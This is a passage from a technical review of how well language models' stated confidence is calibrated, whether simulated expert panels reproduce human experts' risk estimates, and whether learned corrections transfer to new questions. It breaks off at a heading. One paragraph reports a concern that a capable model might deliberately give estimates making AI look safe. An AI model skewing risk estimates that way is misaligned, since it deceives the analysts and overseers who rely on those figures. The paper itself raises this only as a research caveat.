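The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning improves calibration, so analysts cannot rely on it to reduce the errors without a calibration map. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of effort, its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort. The difference between the last two is small compared with the variation between runs. Renda and colleagues found that neither effort nor prompt changes made an important difference to the distributions.

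For some models, effort affects accuracy more than calibration. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's median error was 71% of the true value at low effort, 39% at medium and 37% at high. Such comparisons can mislead if a model answers fewer questions at one effort level. DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of space at low effort and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions, so its low median error there covers only the remaining 11%, which were probably easier.

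Reasoning can also make confidence less accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured models' stated confidence both before and after they solved a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after solving, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Confidence changed much less on trivia questions. An analyst should therefore fit the map to confidence stated at the same effort level, and at the same stage (before or after solving), as the confidence it will correct.

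### When most answers get the same number

The clustering on round numbers mentioned earlier can leave a calibration map with few distinct values to adjust. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on more than 3,000 questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

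A calibration map can turn Gemini's stated 100% into 79%, which is a far better prior, but it gives more than two-thirds of the answers the same probability. Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so on these figures an answer stated at 100% is barely more likely to be right than the average answer. Gemini's reported AUROC is 0.79, but the maximum would be about 0.57 if all these figures came from a single pool of answers. The figures are averages over three data sets, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

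Rounding to multiples of 5% is much less harmful. It changes a probability by at most 2.5 points and adds only about 0.0002 to the average Brier score. But it can be harmful near 0% and 100%, where a small change in probability can be a huge change in odds. Rounding is less common in some reasoning models. On LifeEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a multiple of 5% 18% of the time, compared with an average of 91% for the models that Michael and colleagues classed as chat models.

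Small models bunch their confidence ratings the most. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven of them 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of their confidence ratings were 95% or higher, and two of the models never went below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Cacioli argues that no rescaling can recover distinctions that the models never stated. That is right about individual answers, but rescaling could still correct the average. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy on a hard benchmark. Even an error that large is easy to correct on average if it is about the same for every answer.

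Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 may help a little. All six of Dai and Wang's main models distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on the 0 to 20 scale, after allowing for accuracy. When Cacioli asked for words instead of numbers, with ten categories from "no chance" to "almost certain", the prompt disrupted the models' answers, and five of the seven got fewer than 5% of the trivia questions right. Cacioli tested only one such prompt, so other wordings might work better.

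Combining models may recover some information. The average confidence of Cacioli's seven models had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty, even though each model used little of the scale.

### One map or several?

Whether a global map is enough depends on whether the stated number varies with the error. The table shows whether it is enough for the main biases, assuming the model, prompt and effort level stay the same.

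| Bias | Is a global map enough? | What else the correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals too narrow by a similar factor | Yes | – |
| General overconfidence or underconfidence | Yes | – |
| Confidence responds too weakly to difficulty | Yes, within one type of task | – |
| Same confidence on easy and hard tests | No | Type of task, subject or language |
| Low guesses for common conditions | Probably not | Subject, or data on similar conditions |
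| Confidence in "no" given as the probability of "yes" | No | The model's answer |
| Nearly constant confidence | Only for the average | Another signal, such as agreement among answers |

Adding question features leaves each group with fewer cases from which to learn its correction. Estimating a group's rate r from n questions adds about r(1 − r)/n to the expected Brier score. At a rate of 70%, this is 0.007 for 30 questions. If the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, using separate rates removes an error of 0.05² = 0.0025, so it improves the expected score only with more than about 84 questions per group. If the rates differ as much as those for the reading and logic questions, three or four questions per group would be enough. Between these extremes, the penalised offsets described earlier are a reasonable compromise.

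The decisive test is to fit a global map and a map with question features to the same answers, then compare their Brier or log scores on held-out questions. On forecasting questions, the evidence so far favours simple maps. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator also used the text of each question, but when it was trained only on outcomes, its average Brier score was just 0.002 better than isotonic regression's. The exam results suggest that features would matter much more for a mixture of tasks.

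An analyst could use the answers Hobor and colleagues collected to determine whether the models' interval errors are regular enough to correct, without asking the models any new questions. For each model, the analyst could fit one widening factor across all four data sets and a separate factor for each data set, then compare the interval scores on the 70% of questions that the team kept for testing. If the separate factors gave little improvement, a risk analyst could pool calibration questions from several subjects, which would make it much easier to find enough of them.

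## Do model panels reproduce experts' distributions?

If a panel of simulated experts gave the same distributions as a panel of real ones, risk analysts could use it wherever real experts are too scarce or expensive. It would repeat the experts' mistakes, but it wouldn't need a correction of its own. Several studies have asked both kinds of panel the same questions. They mostly find that the middles of the distributions agree well for probabilities and less well for counts and amounts of money. The simulated panels' spread is usually too small.

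Spread matters even to an analyst who only wants an expected value. Risk models often turn an expert's estimate into a PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6.

Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 attacks a year, with a range from 10 to 200 and a mean of 55. A simulated expert with the same best guess but a range from 20 to 40 has a mean of 30, which is 45% lower.

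### Nine experts and five personas

The most direct comparison comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), in which nine cybersecurity experts filled in a model of ransomware attacks on small firms. The factors included the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage. The experts estimated every factor for five hypothetical AI systems of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest security exercise it could solve. Each expert gave 50 estimates, with a range and a written reason for each, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

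The simulated panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with five personas, each describing a fictitious specialist. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. Because the risk model multiplies its factors, the two panels' estimates of how much AI would increase total risk differed by more than tenfold in some cases.

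The task itself partly explains the good result for probabilities. Both panels saw the same baseline figures for attacks without AI, and probabilities, unlike counts, can't exceed 100%. The experts also agreed with one another much more on probabilities than on quantities.

The simulated experts' estimates were closer together than the real experts', and the distributions also differed in shape. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the real experts' distributions for total risk developed heavier tails, which makes sense because nobody has yet seen what such systems can do. The simulated panel's tails showed no clear pattern and were lightest for AI at the level of late 2025. The tail comparison rescaled every distribution to the same median and the same width in the middle, so the panel's failure to reproduce the experts' tails is separate from its low overall spread.

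Narrow ranges also distorted the averages in other scenarios, which only the simulated experts filled in. The prompt included the range for each baseline figure, but the simulated experts often answered with much narrower and more symmetric ranges. When a baseline range was lopsided, this change alone could lower the mean, as in the PERT example. In two of the nine scenarios, expected harm came out lower with current AI than without it. The simulated experts also gave a substantive reason for this result, saying that current tools might hinder a skilled attacker.

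Sometimes the simulated experts gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though the prompt said that it could do everything the weaker one could. This failure may be less serious than it looks, because the human experts saw all five exercises together, which makes it easier to order estimates consistently. In a similar study, Lorenz and Fritz let simulated experts refer to their earlier answers, and the estimates rose steadily with difficulty.

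The experts' own ranges are an imperfect target too. Murray, Quarks and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as people might if they know their colleagues disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.80 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. The simulated experts' ranges were still less consistent than the human experts' ranges.

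### Closer to one panel than another panel was

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study and two others with panels of five personas, running on either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study. Their best-known result comes from an earlier workshop that Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran with two separate groups of experts and reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The experts estimated a criminal group's chance of creating malware with an AI's help, given the hardest of five exercises that the AI could solve. The chance without AI was set at 25%.

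GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Panel A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 was much closer to Panel A than Panel B was. GPT-5.1 can't have memorized the answers, because its training data ended before the study came out.

Both models were closer to Panel A than to Panel B. If GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Panel A and the panels were 16.6 points apart, then GPT-5.1 was between 11.6 and 21.6 points from Panel B. Its average distance from the two panels was therefore 8 to 13 points, or 0.5 to 0.8 times the distance between them, which is about what one would expect from another human panel. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were generally higher than Panel A's, and Panel B's were generally lower. If that was true for every exercise, Opus was about 29 points from Panel B, and its average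 distance from the two panels was 1.3 times the distance between them.

The human estimates are also a weak benchmark. After people left early and the team excluded two who had misread the question, Panel A had three or four members for each exercise and Panel B had two or three. Panel B's estimates also stayed so close to the 25% baseline that ignoring the AI and answering 25% every time would have been only about 4 points off on the first four exercises. A study this small can show that a model's estimates are reasonable, but not that the model is a better substitute than a third group of experts.

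The workshop also shows why the spread within a human panel can be a poor guide to uncertainty. These are the experts' estimates for the fourth exercise:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 55%, 40%, 60% | 35%, 32% |
| After discussion | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion reduced the range within Panel A from 20 points to 5 and brought Panel B to complete agreement, but the gap between the panels' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Panel A concluded that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so an AI that solves hard exercises would help them a lot, while Panel B concluded that real malware development is much messier than an exercise. An analyst who had only Panel B's final answers would see two experts agreeing on 33% and would not know that an equally qualified group had averaged 58%.

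### Counts of attackers and melting ice

In the repeat of the ransomware study, both simulated panels again stayed close to the experts' median probabilities. The table shows the panels' final medians for two quantities, for the most capable AI:

| Quantity | Without AI | Experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

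Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower quantities than the experts in the original study, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, so simulated experts don't always underestimate quantities. The written reasons don't explain the gap between GPT-5.1 and Opus. Both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, but put very different numbers on them.

The table compares medians, and GPT-5.1's final median for the number of attackers was 27, only 10% below the experts'. In the first round, the experts' average was 52, because some of them gave much higher numbers than the rest. GPT-5.1's average was 27, which is 48% lower. Revisions between the rounds may account for some of the difference, but a panel can match experts' medians and still miss the high estimates that drive expected harm.

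The third study Lorenz and Fritz repeated was a 2019 elicitation in which Bamber and colleagues asked 22 ice specialists how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The specialists gave their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for dates from 2050 to 2300, under low and high warming. Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated panels with the 14 specialists whose answers they could use. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' median of 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the specialists', while Claude Opus 4.1's was much closer to it, and the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

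This study is old enough to be in the models' training data, but their medians should have been closer if they had recalled its results. The shape of their distributions was more encouraging. Like the specialists', they leaned towards high values and widened with later dates and more warming. Claude Sonnet 4.5's distributions in the ransomware study had not widened in this way. One possible reason is that scientists have published many distributions for future sea levels and very few for ransomware.

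Lorenz and Fritz also gave post-2018 ice-sheet measurements to GPT-5.1, and its medians fell by 11–28%. The median for 2300 under high warming, for example, fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. They say this demonstrates that a panel can respond to new evidence, but they don't claim that the size of the change is right.

### An ambiguous question that looked like a bias

In the ransomware study, both simulated panels seemed to have a large bias for one quantity, the average ransom. For the least capable AI, the experts' median was $550,000, while the models' medians were $180,000 and $175,000.

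The cause was the worksheet, which listed an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay and a payment rate of 30%. The question was about the average ransom over all successful attacks, but the experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas arguably read the question more literally, multiplying the two figures and starting from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to specify that the victim had paid, every simulated expert's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

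A recalibration map fitted to the original answers would have tripled the models' estimates, turning a good estimate of $575,000 on the reworded question into more than $1.7 million. Before fitting a correction to experts' answers, an analyst should check that the experts and the model answered the same question, especially if their answers differ by a round factor or by a number that appears in the briefing.

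The models' written reasons didn't always reveal the problem. GPT-5.1's reasons showed the multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.1's didn't mention it, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the model's longer reasoning before it answered. Feedback between rounds then made the problem worse. The one Opus persona that had used the intended reading cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was unusually high. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and pointed out that the others were probably mixing two quantities. In both panels, the outlier used the same reading as the experts, so an analyst should examine outliers before averaging them with the other estimates.

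### Accurate estimates in narrow ranges

None of these comparisons has a true value to check against, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They took three published sets of security tasks, hid one AI agent's success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents' results was off by 12 to 20 points. Without the other agents' scores, the models were off by 13 to 19 points on one set, so memory can't explain most of their accuracy.

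Most of the useful information came from the agents' names. With names and task descriptions hidden, the correlation between estimates and true rates was −0.22 on one set of tasks and −0.40 on another. With both supplied, it rose to 0.97 and 0.92. The correlations were negative because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest, so a guess near that average tends to be low when the true rate is high.

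The ranges were much worse than the estimates, with the coverage of 39–80% mentioned earlier. If the errors follow a normal distribution and average 5 points, a range with 39% coverage extends only about 3 points on either side of the estimate, and it would need to extend about 12 points to reach 95%. This is the clearest evidence that a simulated panel can give accurate estimates with ranges that are too narrow. The questions were also easier than those in a risk model, because the panel could compare each agent with similar ones whose scores were known, whereas a panel estimating the number of attackers has no such comparisons.

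The spread between simulated experts is narrow as well. Lorenz and Fritz report a measure of how much the estimates varied within each panel in the ransomware study:

| Panel | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

After feedback, the experts' spread was about seven times GPT-5.1's. If this measure of spread is proportional to the standard deviation, an analyst who used GPT-5.1's spread as the width of a normal prior would give that prior almost 50 times the weight it would have with the experts' spread.

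Personas do little to widen the spread. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona differed by 4.8 points across models. Feedback reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's average by only 2 to 3 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models as signs of uncertainty, instead of the final spread within a panel. The gap between 27 and 175 in their results for the number of attackers supports this advice, because it is a clear sign of uncertainty.

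Models' estimates can also vary less than people's outside expert panels. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models estimated the probability that the man in a scenario was the pilot. People's answers averaged 78% (standard deviation 15.6 points), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 93% (3.5), and GPT-4o's 87% (6.1).

The glioblastoma study, *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave nearly equivalent priors and that a radiation oncologist found them sensible. It adds that three human experts would be unlikely to agree so closely. The models' agreement may reveal little about how certain the treatment's effect is, because models with similar training can share the same errors, as Zou and Liu found for regression priors. The oncologist's approval is also weaker evidence than an independent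 prior would be, because accepting a plausible distribution is easier than stating one unprompted.

### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

The largest comparison is from economics. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compares 15 models' answers to 885 policy propositions with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. The propositions come from a long-running survey in which leading economists say how far they agree with each one and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

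Most of the models (thirteen) chose the economists' most common answer more often than the average economist, who chose it 52% of the time. The best model chose it 65% of the time.

They did not reproduce the range of opinion. Economists answered "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the models. The table leaves out economists who gave no opinion, which raises their figure to 16.0%:

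| Answer | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The models answered "uncertain" half as often as the economists did, and their average confidence was 7.5 out of 10, compared with the economists' 5.8. The models seem to avoid strong opinions but state more confidence in moderate ones. Each model answered each proposition only once, so the table shows the mix of answers across all propositions, not the distribution for any single one.

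Gürdal and Torul argue that the models' written reasons show stronger convictions than their answers do. They compared each reason with sample justifications for the five possible answers, and from this assigned 22% of the weight to "strongly agree". But answers inferred this way matched the economists' most common answer only 29–38% of the time, compared with 45–65% for the models' actual answers. The method may therefore add noise rather than uncover hidden convictions.

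The models' errors were larger on propositions that divided the economists. This is partly unavoidable, because the most common answer is harder to predict when opinion is evenly split, so the change in the models' confidence on those propositions is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 2.5 points out of 10 for each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes on the five-point answer scale, while Grok 4.1's fell by only 0.7. Some models' confidence therefore responds to expert disagreement, and an analyst could test for this before choosing a model.

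Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower expected calibration error than the economists, which seems to contradict the other results. The economists' error was 0.218, while GPT-5.2's was 0.061 and Grok 4.1's was 0.391. But the study counts an answer as correct if it matches the economists' most common one, so an economist who confidently rejects the usual view counts as badly calibrated even if later events prove them right. The low errors therefore show that most models' confidence roughly matched how often they agreed with the consensus, which isn't evidence that they understood the economy better than the economists.

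### What agreement shows when nobody knows the answer

How much an analyst should learn from a simulated panel's agreement with experts depends on how likely a poor panel would be to agree too. Suppose the analyst gives the panel a 50% chance of being reliable. Suppose also that a reliable panel would come within 5 points of the experts 60% of the time, and that a panel that merely stayed near the baseline figure in the briefing would do so 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so agreement raises the probability that the panel is reliable only from 50% to 60%. Agreement would be much stronger evidence where the experts' answers are far from the baseline, but the panels in these studies tended to diverge from the experts in those cases.

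A model that is a poor substitute for experts can also agree with them by recalling their published answers. In the economics study, Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors jumped by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale for propositions published after its training data ended, while Claude 3 Haiku's errors showed no clear jump. For at least some models, agreement on questions that experts have already answered in public is therefore weak evidence that the model can substitute for experts.

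A simulated panel that reproduced experts' forecasts perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most specialists expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of leading virologists on such a test.

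Jackson and colleagues warn that using models to assess risks from AI is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. A model might misjudge what similar models can do, or a more capable one might deliberately give estimates that make AI look safe. The evidence so far doesn't suggest a consistent bias of this kind. On the ransomware quantities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates than the experts, while Claude Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave much higher ones. Future models could still be biased, and comparing their estimates with each other would not reveal a bias they all shared.

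Replacing the simulated experts with people doesn't entirely remove the circularity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped write the exercise descriptions that human experts read in the malware workshop. In the ransomware study, language models ranked one set of exercises by difficulty, although a human expert checked part of the ranking. If a model misjudges which exercises are hard, that error can affect both panels and make them agree.

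Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing risk models with uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task when they have access to an AI. Such a study can measure the success rate for one step in a risk model, though not the total risk. Before the results come out, the analyst could ask a simulated panel and a human panel for their distributions, then score both with a proper scoring rule once the rate is known. With enough steps from enough studies, this would test the distributions' widths as well as their medians.

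## Does a learned correction hold on new questions?

Analysts fit a correction on questions with known answers, but they need it for questions whose answers are unknown. In most of the tests described so far, both kinds of question came from the same source, which makes the correction more likely to hold. When the topic, period or model changes, the corrected probabilities can be worse than the ones the model stated.

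### From Metaculus and Polymarket to Kalshi

Dai and colleagues ran the clearest test. They fitted several corrections on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied them unchanged to 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. These are the results for forecasts from Qwen3-32B:

| Forecast | Brier score, original sites | ECE, original sites | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
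|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B retrained on outcomes | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and retraining the model all improved the Brier score and ECE on the original sites but worsened both on Kalshi. Only the calibrator, which uses the question as well as the forecast, helped on both the original sites and Kalshi. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling and isotonic regression left the Brier score at 0.258 and raised the ECE from 0.116 to about 0.15, while the calibrator lowered the Brier score to 0.235 and the ECE to 0.061.

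The model ranked the Kalshi questions almost as well as the others, with an AUROC of 0.651 compared with 0.661. So the maps failed mainly because they set the probabilities at the wrong level, probably because the base rate was different. On the original sites, 17% of the test events happened. Dai and colleagues don't give the rate for Kalshi, but their results suggest about 40%. After Platt scaling, Qwen3-32B's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 83% of the original test questions, the same as always leaning towards "no" would achieve. On Kalshi the figure was 60%. Nel's smaller set of Kalshi questions also had a base rate of 40%.

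If that estimate is right, stating 40% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.24 on Kalshi. The model's stated forecasts were hardly better than that, both simple maps were worse, and the calibrator was 5% better. Raising the intercept by about 1.2 would adjust for the change in the rate from 17% to 40%, but the analyst would have to know the new rate in advance.

The topics also differed: politics and government made up 54% of the original questions, while 53% of the Kalshi questions were about financial markets and only 7% about politics. Economics and business made up 17% of the original set, so the calibrator could have learned to treat those questions differently, which would explain its success. But the test covers one new platform and two models from the same family, and Dai and colleagues give no margins of error for it. Going from a prediction market to the failure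 rate of a dam is also a much larger change than going from one prediction market to another.

### Corrections carried between topics and models

The broadest evidence comes from Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They had 13 language models judge answers from a smaller model and state the probability that each was right. The answers covered eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. For each judge, they fitted a correction on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from another. The table shows the average results for the eight main judges, all small open models, over 448 such transfers:

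| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, from one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, from 16 answers on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, from 16 answers on the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

A temperature fitted on 16 answers from the new task lowered the judges' average Brier score more than one fitted on 24 answers from a different task or on 168 answers from all the other tasks. The large improvements are less impressive than they look, because the average score before correction was 0.414. Only the temperature fitted on the new task brought it below 0.25, the score from always stating 50%.

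Corrections learned on another task did more harm to models that were already better judges. Four stronger open models started at 0.299, and Platt scaling from another task worsened their score by 0.018 on average across transfers and made it worse in 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and Platt scaling from another task worsened its score by 0.052. Platt scaling on 16 answers from the new task improved Claude's score by 0.052 and never worsened it. Claude was the only frontier model in the study, but the pattern makes sense, since a model with smaller errors has less to gain from a rough correction and more to lose.

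Afrin and Shihab show why a correction learned on one task can fail on another, even when the model is about equally accurate on both. Suppose a model states 25% confidence for half of its answers and 75% for the other half, and on the old task exactly those shares are right. On the new task, 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are right. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but on the new task every stated probability is off by 50 points. In their data, the gap in accuracy between tasks was only weakly related to how well a correction carried over, with a correlation of 0.25 for answers from one small model and 0.09 for answers from another.

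Some corrections transfer in only one direction. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* fitted isotonic maps to the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave its answers on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, then applied each map to the other set. The map from the easier set reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on the harder set by 0.209, but the map from the harder set raised ECE on the easier set by 0.189. ECE rose more when the map came from a different model. On the same easier problems, a map fitted to Qwen3-4B raised Llama's ECE by 0.458 with isotonic regression and by 0.658 with Platt scaling.

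Even a small change to the input can make a learned correction less effective. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a histogram map to a decision model's confidence on ordinary text, then put the same text in capital letters. The model's ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map reduced it to 0.169 and a new map to 0.116, so the old map achieved 63% of the new map's reduction.

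### How many cases a correction needs

If 80% of 50 past events near some stated probability happened, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057,

or almost 6 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 cases.

Platt scaling makes better use of a small sample because it estimates only two numbers, both from all the cases. Isotonic regression estimates a separate level for each block of neighbouring forecasts, using only the cases in that block. If 50 cases form five blocks of ten, each level has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. With ten times as many cases, the part of the squared error due to limited data shrinks by a factor of about ten for Platt scaling but only about five for isotonic regression. However, the curve that Platt scaling fits can have the wrong shape, and more cases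 don't fix that, so isotonic regression can become more accurate in large samples.

The number of mistakes in the sample matters as well as the number of cases. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that 50 examples improved calibration a lot, but easier problems needed more. Qwen3-4B got 94% of the easier problems right, so 50 of them would contain about three mistakes, too few to show how confident the model is when it is wrong. Platt scaling can fail completely on such samples. In Afrin and Shihab's study, a fifth of the fits had a slope of almost zero, which gives every answer nearly the same probability.

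Partial pooling helps when an analyst has several topics with few cases each. It moves each topic's estimate towards the average for all topics, and moves it further when the topic has fewer cases. For a simple rate, the weight on the topic's own result is

n / (n + v/τ²),

where n is the number of cases in the topic, v is the variance of a single outcome and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across topics. Suppose 80% of all events at some stated probability happened, but only 60% of those in one topic. With v = 0.16 and τ = 0.1, the estimate for that topic is 72% if it has 10 cases and 65% if it has 50.

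For a new topic, n is zero, so the formula gives the overall 80% as the estimate, but the topic's true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. More cases from the old topics make the estimates of the average and of τ more precise, but they don't reduce that uncertainty.

The evidence for partial pooling in forecasting is still limited. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that Platt scaling improved its main score by 0.72 points out of 100, and that adding penalised offsets for each source raised the gain to 0.98. It found no clear overall gain from calibration with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

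### Fitting and checking a correction

A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. Sort the resolved questions by date. Use the oldest to fit the maps, later ones to choose between maps, and the most recent for the final test.
2. Keep all questions about the same event in the same part, along with repeated answers to the same question.
3. Fit a few candidate maps and include "no correction" among them.
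4. Choose the candidate with the best Brier or log score on the second part.
5. Score that candidate once on the final part. An analyst who looks at the result and then changes the map needs new test questions.
6. Resample whole events, not individual forecasts, to get a margin of error for the improvement.
7. Repeat everything for each model version and prompt.

The sixth step can change the conclusion. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had 591 outcomes from 200 questions about data series, because each question resolved on several dates. If the outcomes for one question had a correlation of 0.8, the 591 outcomes would contain about as much information as 230 independent ones. Resampling the 591 outcomes one by one would then make the margin of error too small by a factor of 1.6.

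The final test should also include a constant forecast set to the base rate of the earlier questions. A separate constant for each topic is harder to beat. In the same study, past rates for the data questions ranged from 0% for tenfold jumps in armed conflict to 99% for questions about swimming records. Of the three leading outside systems compared, only Grok 4.20 was clearly better on those questions than a forecast that repeated the past rates.

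Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, propose a strict rule for deciding whether to adopt a correction. For each test question, let D be the squared error after correction minus the squared error before it, and let B be the largest value that D could take. The analyst chooses a stake s between 0 and 1 in advance and multiplies together, over all the questions,

1 − s × D/B.

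The product is like the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting on the correction each time. If the correction doesn't help, the gambler ends with at most $1 on average, so the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most 5%. The analyst adopts the correction only if the product reaches 20.

The product can take many questions to reach 20. If a model states 95%, 75% of the events happen, and the correction to 75% is exactly right, it would typically need about 95 questions with a stake of 0.5. Dey and colleagues replayed the rule 47,400 times on real data. In 43% of the replays, it adopted a correction that lowered the error on further questions, compared with 15% for a more conventional test. An analyst who follows the rule will therefore often keep the stated probabilities, even when a correction would have helped a little.

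Analysts who forecast continually can refit the correction as results arrive. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) does this for weekly stock market forecasts, starting Platt scaling after 26 results and penalizing large coefficients. It also tests a simpler map that shifts all the log-odds until the average forecast matches the long-run base rate. Such a shift might have made the simple maps work on Kalshi, but the base rate should come from records of actual outcomes. When Afrin and Shihab inferred it from the judges' own scores on the new task, the average Brier score got worse by 0.023.

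### Answers that leak into the test

A correction fitted on past questions will be too weak if the model already knows some of the answers. Suppose that events a model gives a 90% chance happen 70% of the time when it doesn't know the outcome. If it remembers that half of the past events it gives 90% did happen, the observed rate for the whole group is 85%. The correction will then turn 90% into 85% on new questions, when the right figure is 70%.

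As with Cooke's seed questions, the safest test questions are about events after the model's training data ended. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that asking a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, because models can't reliably tell when they learned something. If older questions are unavoidable, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives a way to estimate how much they inflate the model's score, with a margin of error.

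Web search can also reveal answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* filtered results by date, had a language model remove suspicious pages, cut off data series at the forecast date, and blocked sites that might give the answer. A second model still flagged 1.5% of the remaining results, and 14 of the 76 questions that used web search had at least one flagged result.

The choice of questions can also leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. People who later write test questions from news reports will find few reports about the company, so they will rarely ask about its results for the following year. Forecasters at the time could have faced many such questions. The test set therefore has the wrong mix of outcomes, and a correction fitted to it will reflect the wrong base rate.

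### New versions of the model

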